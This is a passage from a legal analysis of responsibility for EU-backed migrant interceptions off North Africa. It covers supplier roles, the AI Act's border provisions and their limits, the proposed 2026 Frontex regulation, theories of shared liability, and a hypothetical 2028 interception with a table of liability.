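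Nexa's argument about capability is a serious one, because a prosecutor must show that the product helped with the crime. But it is incomplete, because police can use a record of who contacts whom to find a dissident without reading any messages. The dispute over names is a more practical obstacle. Nexa stopped its activities in 2022, and a victim who wins against a company without assets may receive nothing. After a business changes owners, it can also be hard to find an administrator who has kept the contract and its maintenance records.

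### Does the customer alone decide?

Suppliers commonly answer such accusations by saying they sell a lawful tool and the customer decides how to use it. This is partly true of any product, but more convincing for some than others.

| Product or service | Who operates it | What the supplier can learn | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron drone | ADAS staff | Where the aircraft finds boats and, if it stays overhead, who picks people up | Its own flights |
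| Phone-extraction tool | Police officers | Which force has it; usually little about individual searches | Licences and software updates |
| National identity database | Government officials | Its design, and more if the supplier maintains it | Maintenance and technical support |
| Interception system | Intelligence officers | Who ordered it and for what; more if its engineers work on site | Repairs, updates and training |

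Updates give suppliers power over some tools. Phone makers keep closing security gaps, so extraction software becomes much less useful if the police cannot update it. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police had used Cellebrite's products against journalists and activists, and two months later the company said it had stopped the customers concerned from using them. Cellebrite could also ask how Senegalese border police use its device at Rosso.

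Remote access to every search would help a supplier notice abuse, but it would also give a foreign company access to another country's police files, which Senegal could reasonably refuse. A supplier can instead require the tool to keep a tamper-proof log that an independent authority can inspect, and cut off updates if the customer deletes it. A customer's refusal to accept such a log would be a warning sign.

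ADAS operates the Heron, so its best defence is that Frontex decides whom to alert. That bears on whether the company contributed enough to a detention to be an accomplice, but it does not help much on the question of what the company knew. Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics published their findings about the Heron in December 2022, naming ADAS, and Airbus signed the follow-on contract two years later. The company could have asked Frontex to record every alert and keep the drone overhead until the interception ended. It is not public whether it did, but a prosecutor or a court could ask for the correspondence.

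## Since 2021: the AI Act and the new Frontex proposal

A court can use correspondence such as that between Airbus and Frontex only if someone has kept it. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for some software. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it, or on the deployer, which uses it.

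### What the act requires at the border

The high-risk list's entry for migration, asylum and border control covers four kinds of system used by or on behalf of public authorities or EU agencies: lie detectors and similar tools; tools that assess whether someone entering the EU poses a security, health or irregular migration risk; tools that help officials decide applications for asylum, visas or residence permits; and tools that detect, recognise or identify people. Software that only verifies travel documents is exempt.

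In 2023 the European Parliament also wanted the AI Act's high-risk list to include software that forecasts migration movements, but the final text leaves it out. A program that predicts how many people will leave Libya next week is therefore not high-risk under the Act, even if planners use its forecast to decide where to fly a drone.

Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, test for accuracy, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. For most border systems, providers check their own compliance, without an outside inspector. Deployers have to assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

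A public body must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system. It has to describe how and for how long it will use the system, which groups this may affect, what harm they risk, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The European Ombudsman had suggested human rights assessments for trust fund projects, whereas the AI Act makes this assessment compulsory. The public body sends the results to a supervisory authority. For Frontex this is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which can fine EU bodies up to 750,000 euros for breaching most of the act's duties.

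Providers and public deployers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries for border control go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can open. The act also exempts border authorities from adding the summary of their rights assessment that other public deployers must provide. A journalist therefore could not use the database to find out whether Frontex uses a particular program or what harm Frontex expected from it.

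Most of these duties do not apply yet. Amendments made in 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus package postponed the main application date for border systems by sixteen months.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new high-risk border systems | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
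| AI components of the EU's migration databases in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

If Frontex already uses a program that the act classes as high-risk, it may therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

### Where the act stops

The act covers every deployer based in the EU, wherever the people concerned are. It covers providers and deployers in third countries only when somebody uses the system's output in the EU. The legislators explained in Recital 22 that they included the third-country rule to prevent circumvention and protect people located in the Union. Their example is a European company that sends data to a foreign contractor, which processes it with a high-risk system and returns the results.

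The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an authority bases a significant decision about them on a high-risk system. But it covers affected persons only if they are in the Union, so a detainee in Tripoli probably can't claim that right, even against a European deployer such as Frontex. Anyone may complain to a supervisory authority, however, and a rescue organisation could do so based on its own observations.

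Article 2(4) also exempts foreign authorities when they use AI in law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state, even if the output reaches the EU. Their country must provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Under the same recital, supervisory authorities should assess the safeguards, and the exemption may also cover companies that work for the foreign authority. But the act does not set a deadline for the assessment or require anyone to publish a list of approved partners, so a government could rely on the exemption for years before anyone examined the safeguards.

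The act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover a system that also serves law enforcement or public security, so Frontex could hardly use the exclusion for ordinary border surveillance. Operation Irini, a military mission, has a better claim to the exclusion for software used only to detect arms shipments, but that claim would weaken if Irini used the same software to find migrants' boats.

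The long transition for databases mostly affects people who reach a European border or apply to travel to Europe. It covers Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' biometric data, and the system that will screen visa-free travellers. If the risk indicators from Frontex's unit count as AI and enter service before August 2027, travellers could face them for more than three years before the high-risk rules apply.

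The act also lets European companies sell systems abroad that it bans in the EU. For example, it bans software that infers a person's race or religion from biometric data such as a face, but it would not stop a European company from selling that software to police in Tunis or Tripoli. In 2023 the Parliament proposed extending the bans to exports by companies based in the EU, but the final text does not include this. A company may still need an export licence. The act would cover an EU agency that used banned software abroad itself, since it applies to deployers based in the EU without limiting where they use a system.

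### Frontex software that flags a boat

Frontex has its headquarters in Warsaw, so the AI Act covers it as a deployer even when a boat is just off the Libyan coast. It is uncertain whether vessel detection is high-risk, because the act's high-risk list refers to detecting "natural persons" and the software detects hulls and radar echoes. Most of the ships it flags are probably trawlers, tankers and other vessels with no connection to migration. The legislators could easily have mentioned ship detection if they had wanted to include it.

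But the entry depends on the system's purpose, and a border agency searching for unregistered rubber boats off Libya is looking for the people in them. Finding a boat is the only practical way to find its passengers from the air, and they face the same consequences whether the software recognised a person or only the boat.

The act defines a system's purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A tool advertised for spotting migrants' boats is therefore probably high-risk, while one sold for general ship tracking probably is not. If Frontex uses the general tool for a high-risk purpose, the act treats Frontex as the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

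On the better reading, software designed or adjusted to find migrants' boats should count as detecting people, and so should a program that counts passengers in thermal images. It is less clear whether Eurosur's general vessel detection should count. A court could also decide that the words "natural persons" exclude all software that looks only for vessels, and then none of the act's high-risk duties would apply to it.

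If the duties do apply, the logs would be the most useful part for victims. They could show when the software flagged a boat and perhaps whether an officer saw the alert. Victims have five years to claim damages from the EU, but Frontex might lawfully delete the logs after six months, possibly before a survivor in detention has found a lawyer.

### A face database run by a partner government

If police in Senegal use facial recognition software that the EU paid for, they are deployers in a third country, and the act does not cover them as long as they use the results in Senegal. It does not cover a European supplier for that sale either, since the supplier did not market the system in the EU. The Commission has no duties under the act as the funder. It would have duties only if it did more than pay, for instance if it had the system developed and put it into service in the EU under its own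 name.

The supplier might still follow European standards in practice. A company that sells the same product to French or Spanish police has to document and test it for them, and would probably not build a worse version for Senegal. But the deployer has to carry out the rights assessment, and the Senegalese police are exempt from that duty. The act would therefore not require anyone to assess what happens to people whom the software matches wrongly.

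The position changes if the Spanish authorities use the output of a Senegalese search to help identify someone in Spain whom they want to return, because the output is then used in the EU. Senegal could rely on the exemption in Article 2(4) only if the search was part of law enforcement or judicial cooperation and its safeguards were adequate.

### An alert produced in Tunisia and used in Italy

Tunisia does not yet have its coastal surveillance system. If the system eventually uses AI to detect boats and the Tunisian authorities send an alert to Rome, Italian officers will be using its output in the EU. The act could then apply to the Tunisian authorities, provided the system is high-risk. However, the binding article refers to output that "is used" in the Union, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. A system that Tunisia built to guide its own patrols, and that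 only occasionally produced an alert for Rome, would meet the article's wording but not the recital's.

Tunisia would presumably claim the exemption for law enforcement cooperation. The act defines law enforcement as preventing, detecting and prosecuting crime, executing criminal penalties and guarding against threats to public security. An alert about suspected smugglers fits this definition, but a request to rescue people from a leaking boat fits it poorly. Tunisia would also have to show adequate safeguards, and reports that its authorities had rounded up Black people and left them in the desert would count heavily against it.

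Losing the exemption might change little, however, because an Italian regulator has no practical way to inspect a control room in Tunis and probably couldn't collect a fine from the Tunisian state.

The Italian coast guard is much easier to reach, but it would probably not be a deployer, because it uses the alert and not the system that produced it. Under the recital, European authorities that receive such output "remain accountable" for using it in line with EU law, but the rules on rescue, asylum and fundamental rights already applied to them. The recital does not oblige Italy to find out how the Tunisian software works or how often it is wrong.

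In all three cases, whether the act applies depends on who uses the system and where its output is used, not on whom the output concerns. Another recital forbids European authorities from using AI to circumvent their duties towards refugees or infringe the principle of non-refoulement. This is the closest the act comes to addressing pullbacks, but recitals guide the interpretation of a law and do not create duties by themselves.

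### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, has its own treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU signed it on the first day. The treaty covers activities by public authorities, and by private actors working for them, at any stage of an AI system's life if they could interfere with human rights, whether or not the output is used in Europe. A company that flies a drone for Frontex could be such a private actor.

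The convention also fits the Senegalese example better than the AI Act. Under its explanatory report, a system's lifecycle includes its supply, so a European authority that gave a partner a face database could be covered even if it never used the database itself. Parties must assess risks to human rights, take account of the views of those affected where appropriate, and consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium.

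The AI convention's weakness is that most of its duties refer back to human rights obligations that the parties already have. If Italy owes passengers nothing under the European Convention on Human Rights because they are outside its jurisdiction, the AI convention gives them little more. It requires remedies only to the extent that existing international obligations do, and it has no court where victims could bring a case. States meet in a conference to discuss how they apply it.

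Both the convention and the AI Act make exceptions for national security. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though it presumes that these activities respect international human rights law. The AI Act's exclusion has no such condition, but the act does provide for regulators and fines. Since the EU relies largely on the act to implement the convention, the act's limits abroad will probably also limit how the EU applies the convention there.

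### The Commission's plan for a larger Frontex

On 27 October 2026, thirteen months before the AI Act's main border rules are due to apply, the Commission proposed a new Frontex regulation. Streppel had pointed out in *Frontex mandate review 2026* that the current one was due for review that year. The Commission's press release, which the Norwegian EU law site Europalov reproduces in *(Forslag) Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) .../... om Den europeiske grense- og kystvakt* (2026), sets out three priorities: pooled resources, more returns and faster crisis response.

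The often-quoted figure of 30,000 officers is a long-term target. According to Salzano, by 2034 the corps would have 17,500 members and 6,000 national officers would form a reserve. The Commission wants to give Frontex 11.8 billion euros for 2028 to 2034, compared with almost 6 billion in the current budget period, according to The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026).

Frontex could also lease equipment, own it jointly with member states and act as a central purchasing body for them, including for AI-enabled tools. If Frontex chose a detection program and twenty national forces used it, each force would be a deployer under the AI Act and would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. But the act lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, so one assessment could end up being used for very different borders. Joint purchasing could also make oversight easier,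 because Frontex could require longer log storage in a single contract.

### Returns from one third country to another

The biggest legal change concerns returns. Under the proposal, Frontex could help organise and carry out operations that take people who have never entered the EU from one third country to another. The EU would first have to conclude an agreement with the country concerned. In the Council of the EU's *The future of Frontex* (2026), written before the proposal, the Council presidency had asked governments how Frontex should support returns from third countries, "particularly in key transit countries".

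Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for migration, said it was not clear who would be responsible for the return orders and that this would be part of the agreement, according to The Brussels Times. This matters because Frontex's duty to check return decisions, which the Court of Justice confirmed in *WS and Others v Frontex*, comes from EU rules on returns by member states. If Tunisia ordered the return, Frontex would be checking a Tunisian document, and the agreement would have to settle what the document must contain and whether the person could appeal against it.

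In other respects these operations would be easier to challenge than alerts to Libya. If Frontex staff were on the plane, the EU could not claim that it had only passed on information. The journey would also cross a border, so it would be refoulement in the ordinary sense if the person faced torture at the destination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds Frontex as an EU agency and has no clause limiting it to people within a state's jurisdiction. A claimant would still have to separate Frontex's share of the damage from that of the third country, over which the EU courts in Luxembourg have no jurisdiction.

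The proposal also gives Frontex a legal basis for assisting third countries with returns, including at "return hubs", centres outside the EU to which member states could send people they have ordered to leave. The new Return Regulation, which entered into force on 16 October 2026, introduced these hubs. Salzano warns that member states may set them up through informal arrangements, which makes it doubtful whether parliaments could examine the terms beforehand or courts review them afterwards. Formal EU agreements, like those the Commission promises for returns between third countries, would allow more scrutiny because the European Parliament would normally have to consent to them.

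### What data would travel

Returning someone requires the cooperation of the receiving country, which usually wants proof of the person's identity before issuing travel papers. The Commission has therefore proposed a second regulation to digitalise return procedures across the EU. In *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, the Protect Not Surveil coalition objects that the data sent to third countries could include biometrics, travel history, health information and the grounds for the return.

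The coalition's objection is strongest for data on the grounds for return. Consular officials need a name, a nationality and perhaps fingerprints, and a doctor may need some health information. They do not need to know why a member state wants the person to leave, and a file that mentions a failed asylum claim could endanger someone whose government punishes people for seeking protection abroad.

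The Commission has not found that Libya, Tunisia or Senegal protects personal data adequately, so under EU data protection law Frontex could transfer data there only with an agreement that has sufficient safeguards, or by relying on an exception such as an important public interest. Neither gives people much control over their data after the transfer. If police in the receiving country arrested someone on the basis of a European file, that person could sue Frontex for sending it, but could not get a European court to order the police to delete it.

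According to EDRi, Frontex could also process personal data in Eurosur in exceptional cases. The data could include facial images, age, gender and physical or mental state. The coalition fears that officials could combine these with social media data or with facial recognition. The proposal mentions AI-enabled purchasing, but this does not show that Frontex plans such a combination. The Commission also wants to extend Eurosur to third countries. Processing personal data in Eurosur while extending it to those countries would make the existing ban on giving them identifying information much more important.

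Frontex would also get an Online Monitoring and Response Centre to watch public social media posts about topics such as smuggling and irregular crossings. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, reports that the centre would seek "trusted flagger" status under the EU's law on online platforms, which would oblige platforms to prioritise its notices. Protect Not Surveil calls this an extrajudicial power to police the internet. That description overstates the power, because platforms would still decide whether to remove a post.

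Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals or to demand information about users, and 28 organisations argue that platforms would then treat its notices as orders in practice. Jahangir points out that the Commission's own draft guidelines recommend keeping the roles of sending notices and issuing orders separate. However, the guidelines refer to authorities that issue orders themselves, while Frontex could only request them.

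The proposal would also let the centre cooperate with non-EU authorities on "the response to the online content identified". In a country that prosecutes people who help migrants, that response could mean arresting the author of a post. According to EDRi, the European Data Protection Supervisor stopped the EU's asylum agency from monitoring social media in 2019. The Supervisor would also supervise Frontex's monitoring.

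### Monitoring and complaints

The Commission relies mostly on the existing system to address concerns about abuse. Frontex's Fundamental Rights Office examines allegations, and its monitors must report suspected violations to the national authorities. On a flight between two third countries, those authorities might belong to the government that ordered the return. If Tunisian police had abused someone before the flight, for example, a report to the Tunisian authorities would do little to help that person.

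The reform of Frontex's complaints procedure, which the agency's management board blocked, is still pending, according to eucrim's *Annual Report 2025*, a summary of the Consultative Forum's findings. The forum also found limited progress on Frontex's "debriefings", interviews in which officers gather intelligence from newly arrived people. EDRi reports that the new Frontex proposal would write these interviews into law, and objects that people have no access to a lawyer during them.

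National monitoring is behind schedule as well. Under the EU's new migration rules, member states were to have independent monitoring bodies working by mid-June 2026. *Gaps persist in fundamental rights monitoring and investigations of rights violations* (2026), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports that several are not fully established and that only a few have begun monitoring. These bodies monitor the EU's borders, so they would not be present at a third-country airport or at Frontex headquarters in Warsaw, where officers decide whom to alert about a boat.

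None of the main changes in the Commission's press release concerns those alerts. The press release describes Frontex's role in saving lives at sea only as background, and it announces no rule on when Frontex may notify Tripoli or what it must record when it does.

### The Commission's reasons and its critics

According to the Commission, irregular crossings have more than halved in two years and the return rate has risen to over 30 per cent, but a changed security environment calls for a stronger response. It argues that Frontex can pool equipment and expertise that no member state could maintain alone. It also refers to this year's crisis in Ceuta, the Spanish city on the Moroccan coast, which it has blamed partly on social media disinformation. Brunner added that governments had asked for the expansion.

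These figures support the returns plan better than the plan for more border guards. If fewer than a third of return decisions lead to a departure, central coordination of flights may well help. Falling arrivals make it harder to justify tripling the border corps, so the Commission has to rely on the risk of sudden crises. Auditors also questioned in 2021 whether Frontex could carry out its previous expansion, and a follow-up three years later found that some recommendations were still outstanding.

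Protect Not Surveil compares the future Frontex with ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, and the Green MEP Tineke Strik also referred to ICE in criticising the plan. The comparison captures the shift towards returns, but national authorities would still decide who has to leave the EU. The coalition had already objected, in EDRi's *ProtectNotSurveil coalition raises alarm about EU’s Frontex expansion plans*, that the Commission intended to weaken data protection rules so that Frontex could do more to detect crime. Amnesty International USA complains more broadly in its press release *EU* (2026) that powers, staff and money would grow without a matching increase in safeguards and transparency. Salzano's criticism is harder for the Commission to dismiss than the comparison with ICE, because the Commission's own evaluation of the current regulation identified many of the structural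 problems that the proposal leaves unresolved.

The proposal is not law, and the 2019 regulation continues to apply until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text. The Commission gathered views between July and November 2025. Parliament and the Council now have to negotiate, and either can insist on amendments or reject the proposal. They will settle the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 in a separate procedure that requires the member states' unanimous agreement, so Frontex could receive its new powers without the 11.8 billion euros.

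## Proposals for dividing responsibility among many contributors

The Frontex proposal's joint purchasing and return flights between third countries would add contributors to a chain that already has many. Philosophers and lawyers have worked for decades on how to divide responsibility when many people contribute to one harm, and EU legislators could still use some of their ideas.

### Many hands and machines that learn

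The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the results. Blaming whoever is in charge ignores how much freedom subordinates have, and blaming the whole organisation holds no individual accountable. Thompson preferred to judge each official by whether their acts or omissions helped to cause the result, and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

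These questions apply well to an interception. A duty officer in Warsaw who notifies Tripoli contributes to a return and probably knows it. The same is true of a director who approves the policy of notifying Tripoli, or a Commission official who reads the monthly reports on abuse in Libya and continues to deliver patrol boats. Investigators may stop at the duty officer, who is the easiest to identify, but one person's moral responsibility does not reduce another's, so the director is no less guilty because the officer is guilty too. Compensation does have to be divided, because a victim's loss is limited and somebody has to pay all of it.

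Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied Thompson's idea to software in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. The program contained errors, and the manufacturer had left out hardware safeguards and was slow to believe the hospitals. Besides many hands, Nissenbaum saw three obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. She wanted producers to pay for defects without proof of fault, which is roughly what the EU's new Product Liability Directive requires.

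Andreas Matthias went further in 2004, arguing that in some cases nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does, which he called a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person can predict and control its behaviour, but a machine that keeps learning while in use can acquire rules that neither its programmer nor its operator could foresee. The philosopher Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that people determine whether such a gap opens, because they choose whether to use the machine and who will answer for it, and they can refuse to use one that nobody understands.

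"Many hands" describes the Libyan chain much better than "responsibility gap". In the published evidence on the flights, people watch the video and choose whom to alert. Even if software found every boat, the harm would come, predictably, from what people did with its position. Matthias's argument comes closest to applying when a program misses a boat that then sinks, because nobody chose to ignore the boat and the developers may be unable to explain the error. But a detection program is usually trained before use and then stays the same until the next update, so an agency can measure how often it misses small boats in rough seas. People also set the threshold at which it raises an alarm and decide whether officers look at the images it does not flag. A court could ask about all of these choices. The more likely danger is that officials will blame the computer, as Nissenbaum described.

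### The Guiding Principles of 2020

International law usually examines each state's responsibility separately, which works poorly for a long chain of contributors. In the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, Nollkaemper and colleagues proposed fifteen principles to address this problem. The principles apply when several states or international organisations commit wrongful acts that together contribute to an "indivisible" injury, meaning that a factual test cannot separate the effects of each contribution.

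Some contributions are each enough to cause the harm on their own. In 2011 a boat carrying 72 people ran out of fuel and drifted along the Libyan shore. It washed up after 16 days, and only 11 people survived. Italy and Malta, among others, had received distress signals and had vessels in the area, so either state's failure to attempt a rescue was arguably enough to cause the deaths. In an interception, the contributions usually cause the harm only in combination. A patrol crew may never find the boat without a message from Warsaw, and the message leads to detention only if a crew acts on it. The commentary lists "informing and facilitating interdiction at sea" among its examples of assistance.

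The principles do not prescribe one test of causation. Under one test the commentary suggests, conduct need only have played a more than minimal role in a combination of causes that produced the harm. An alert would meet that test much more easily than the EU courts' requirement of a determining cause. Much like Thompson, the drafters also reject the argument that a contributor should escape responsibility because others had already done enough to cause the harm.

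Each responsible state or organisation would then owe the victim full reparation unless its contribution was negligible, in which case it might owe a part. Whoever pays can recover the others' shares from them. Those who share responsibility must also press each other to stop the wrong and to provide any remedy that only one of them can provide. This last duty may matter more than money to someone still detained in Libya. The commentary cites the case of Rahmatullah, whom British forces captured in Iraq and transferred to American custody. In 2011 the British Court of Appeal held that Britain had to demand his return. The Americans refused, so the duty has its limits, but the EU pays for much of what the Libyan coast guard uses and ought to have more influence over Libya than Britain had over the United States.

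Murray (2021) notes in *Liability In Solidum in the Law of International Responsibility* that commentators generally advise against importing joint and several liability from national law. They have good reason, because a national court that makes one wrongdoer pay everything can usually order the others to reimburse that wrongdoer, whereas no international court is likely to order Libya to reimburse the EU. In a British case about the debts of an international organisation with 23 member states, Lord Templeman said that enforcing such liability without enforcing contributions from the other members would be "devoid of logic and justice".

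Someone has to bear the risk that Libya will not pay, and it is fairer to place that risk on a European body that chose to work with Libyan forces than on the person those forces detained. States sometimes contribute without a court order. After Australia settled Nauru's claim over phosphate mining on the island, Britain and New Zealand, which had administered Nauru with Australia, paid part of the cost. Libya is unlikely to do the same, but the prospect of paying Libya's share might make European governments more careful about whom they equip.

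Chimni (2020), in *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, criticises the project from the perspective of poorer states. He objects that it leaves out the responsibility that states share with companies, so it would not cover the firm that flies the drone. He also thinks the rules should treat weak states differently. Under a rule of full reparation, Tunisia or Senegal could owe the whole sum, just as Italy could.

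The principles also do not establish a court. Their drafters want the ICJ to apply the Monetary Gold principle narrowly, as it did when it let Nauru sue Australia alone. A narrow application would help less in cases of complicity, because a ruling against Italy would still depend on whether Libya had acted unlawfully.

### Power over a person's rights

A victim can rely on the Guiding Principles only against a state that owed them a duty. Under human rights treaties this depends on jurisdiction, which some lawyers would base on a state's power over a person's rights instead of its physical control of the person. The UN Human Rights Committee took this approach to the right to life in a 2018 general comment and applied it to Italy in *A.S.* in 2021. Violeta Moreno-Lax, who submitted the *S.S.* application, developed a version for the Strasbourg court in a 2020 article. She argues that judges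 should ask whether a state's laws, planning, funding and operational messages together give it control over what happens to people at sea, even if none of its officers touches them.

This theory is hard to limit. A government that trains a foreign police force could owe treaty rights to everyone the force arrests. In *S.S.* the European Court of Human Rights also worried that states would stop answering distress calls. Carlier and Frasca read the decision as rejecting any idea of indirect, functional or remote control.

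A narrower version would avoid most of these problems by covering only the decision that the state controls. If Rome's rescue centre is the only one that knows about a boat, it would owe the passengers a careful choice among the available ships, but not housing or an asylum procedure. The court accepted in *Al-Skeini* that a state can owe some of the convention's rights without owing all of them. Starting the duty when the phone rings, rather than when somebody answers, would also remove the incentive to ignore calls. This version would cover an order like the one Rome allegedly gave on 10 May 2017, when it told a rescue ship run by Sea-Watch to stand by. It would not cover general funding, or Frontex, since the EU has not joined the convention.

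### The Europol model and parallel liability

Europol, the EU's police agency, is already subject to joint and several liability. *Court of Justice Establishes Joint and Several Liability* (Riehle, 2024) recounts how Europol secured data from two mobile phones in 2018 at the request of the Slovak authorities, after the murder of the Slovak journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová. Intimate messages from a suspect, the businessman Marián Kočner, then reached the press. He claimed 100,000 euros from Europol, but the General Court dismissed the claim in 2021, partly because he had not linked the harm to Europol's conduct.

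In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law makes Europol and the member state concerned jointly and severally liable for unlawful data processing during their cooperation. A claimant must show that the unlawful processing happened during that cooperation, but not which of the two was at fault. Either can be required to pay the full compensation, and they settle their shares afterwards, if necessary before Europol's management board. The court awarded the claimant in this case, Kočner, 2,000 euros.

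De Coninck (2023), in *Europol's Joint and Several Liability Regime*, had already connected the dispute with the WS family's case against Frontex and called for clear rules on joint responsibility. The SHARED Project's *Joint Guidelines on "Shared Responsibility" for European Integrated Border Management*, on which academics worked with NGOs and EU and UN bodies, contain such rules. They start from the problem of many hands and propose letting victims address every claim to Frontex, which would later recover the other responsible parties' shares.

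The drafters think this needs no new legislation, because the Frontex regulation already has an article headed *Shared responsibility*. That article is a weak basis for their view because, although it describes border management as a shared task of Frontex and national authorities, it leaves member states "primary responsibility" for their own sections of the border and does not deal with compensation.

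Advocate General Ćapeta made a stronger argument in her June 2025 opinion on the *WS* appeal, that Frontex and Greece could both be liable for the same damage if no return decision existed. Either could have kept the family off the plane by checking, so the same omission was attributable to both. In *Kočner*, by contrast, nobody could tell whether Europol or Slovakia had committed the wrong. *Advocate General Ćapeta's Opinion in WS and Others v Frontex* (Kunst, 2025) explains that she did not read *Kočner* as allowing joint liability only where legislation expressly provides for it. Verfassungsblog's *We Were Just Cooperating!* (Salzano, 2025) adds that victims should not have to work out who did what when the chains of command are blurred.

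Frontex objected that the judges in Luxembourg would first have to decide whether Greece was liable under Greek law, which is outside their jurisdiction. This objection is serious if the court must divide the damage between Frontex and Greece, but much weaker if it only has to decide whether Frontex's own fault contributed to a loss that cannot be divided. The lack of an express provision on joint and several liability is a bigger difficulty, because the Court of Justice regards such liability as an exception to the general principles. EU Law Analysis (2026) points out that the Court did not rule out parallel liability. Judges may still hesitate to go further without legislation. In the regulation they are about to negotiate, Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by giving Frontex a liability article modelled on Europol's.

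The WS family brought claims in two courts, against Greece in Strasbourg and against Frontex in the EU courts. Greece settled the Strasbourg complaint, agreeing to pay 12,500 euros to each of the six family members, 75,000 in total, plus 1,500 for costs. The settlement was approved in February 2023 (CJEU, *WS*, 2025). From Frontex, the family claims about 96,200 euros for material damage and 40,000 for non-material damage. If the General Court decides that the settlement covers the same losses, no more than about 61,000 euros of the claim would remain, but the family could claim more if the court finds that Frontex caused separate damage. Favi's *The Shared Responsibility of Frontex and the Member States* examines which court is competent and how to assess compensation in such cases.

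These rules were not written for pullbacks. Europol's liability regime covers an agency and a member state, so at most it is a model for claims against Frontex together with Italy or Malta. A court with no jurisdiction over Libya could still order Frontex to pay compensation for a whole detention, since full liability does not require every wrongdoer to be in court. The court would first have to accept that the alert was wrongful and helped cause the detention.

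### A presumption, and records made in advance

Carlier and Frasca propose a rebuttable presumption linking a state to the foreign forces it funds, which would help claimants in Strasbourg at an earlier stage. They model it on *Hamoudi*, but that case was about proving what happened. In *S.S.*, the judges knew about Italy's money, boats and training and held that these did not amount to control. Italy could probably rebut the presumption by showing, as it did in *S.S.*, that the Libyan crew had ignored its requests. The presumption would be more useful if it applied to a particular interception. Once applicants had evidence that a European aircraft had been overhead or that a European centre had received a call, the state would have to produce its messages for a judge to read, though it might still win.

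Responsibility can be divided among contributors only if there is a record of their messages. The SHARED guidelines would require Frontex to disclose the chain of command for its activities, including changes during an operation, and to accept requests for documents from people outside the EU. A decision log could go further by recording, for each boat, when a person or program first detected it, whether an officer looked at the image, which ships were in range, and whom the officer alerted and why. Frontex could keep the log for at least five years, the period in which victims can claim damages.

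Frontex would object that smugglers could learn its patrol patterns from the log and that an officer handling an emergency has no time for paperwork. A judge could read the log in confidence, and the messaging system could record most of it automatically, leaving the officer to enter only the reason for choosing a recipient. The log would also protect an officer who had looked for another ship and found none.

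Funding conditions would apply before harm occurs. The Commission can already suspend support, but it did not do so in Libya even when auditors found clear signs that one of its own conditions for suspension had been met. Suspension could instead be automatic, so that if a government refused inspectors entry to a detention centre, the next patrol boat would not be delivered. Governments might then turn to other suppliers, but that would not make the EU any more responsible for what happened next. People at sea might also lose a vessel that could have rescued them, so automatic suspension makes more sense for buses and patrol boats than for radios and life jackets.

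Independent monitoring is limited because Libya can keep monitors out. Even within Europe, Frontex's fundamental rights officer depended on the authority under investigation in the WS case. The Greek police investigated themselves and kept their findings confidential, and the family, who complained in January 2017, waited until October 2020 for a final report. Eurojus' *The Luxembourg Showdown* mentions the idea of a board of appeal for Frontex. Such a board could examine Frontex's alerts in Warsaw without access to Libya, but it could do little for people already detained there.

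### An invented interception

Suppose that at 06:10 on a day in March 2028 a program flags a warm shape in a drone's thermal video. The contractor's operator zooms in and sees a rubber boat with about 40 people and no life jackets. At 06:20 an officer in Warsaw sends the position to two rescue centres. One belongs to the EU member state whose rescue region the boat is in, and it does not respond. The other belongs to a partner government that has joined the UN covenant but not the European convention. A merchant ship is 90 minutes away, but nobody calls it. At 08:30 a patrol boat paid for by the Commission picks the people up. One of them, Amina, spends seven months in detention in the partner country, where guards beat her.

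The table assumes that the law is otherwise as it stands in 2026.

| Actor | Contribution | What it knew | Rule that could reach it | Forum | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | Its program flagged the boat | That Frontex was looking for migrants' boats | Product liability | National court | The program worked as intended |
| Drone contractor | Its operator confirmed the boat | That such sightings often end in returns | Liability for fault | Court where the company has its seat | Frontex chose whom to alert, and foreign law probably applies |
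| Frontex | Alerted the partner and did not call the merchant ship | The same, and UN reports on detention | Non-contractual liability | General Court in Luxembourg | Proving that the alert was the determining cause |
| Member state | Did not respond | The boat's position and the partner's record | Right to life and ban on ill-treatment | Its own courts, then Strasbourg or the UN Human Rights Committee | No physical control, and the committee cannot order payment |
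| Commission | Paid for the patrol boat | Its monitors' reports | Non-contractual liability | General Court in Luxembourg | It delivered the boat years earlier |
| Partner government | Its crew seized the passengers and its officials detained them | Everything | UN covenant | Its own courts, or the UN committee if it accepts complaints | It ignores adverse findings |
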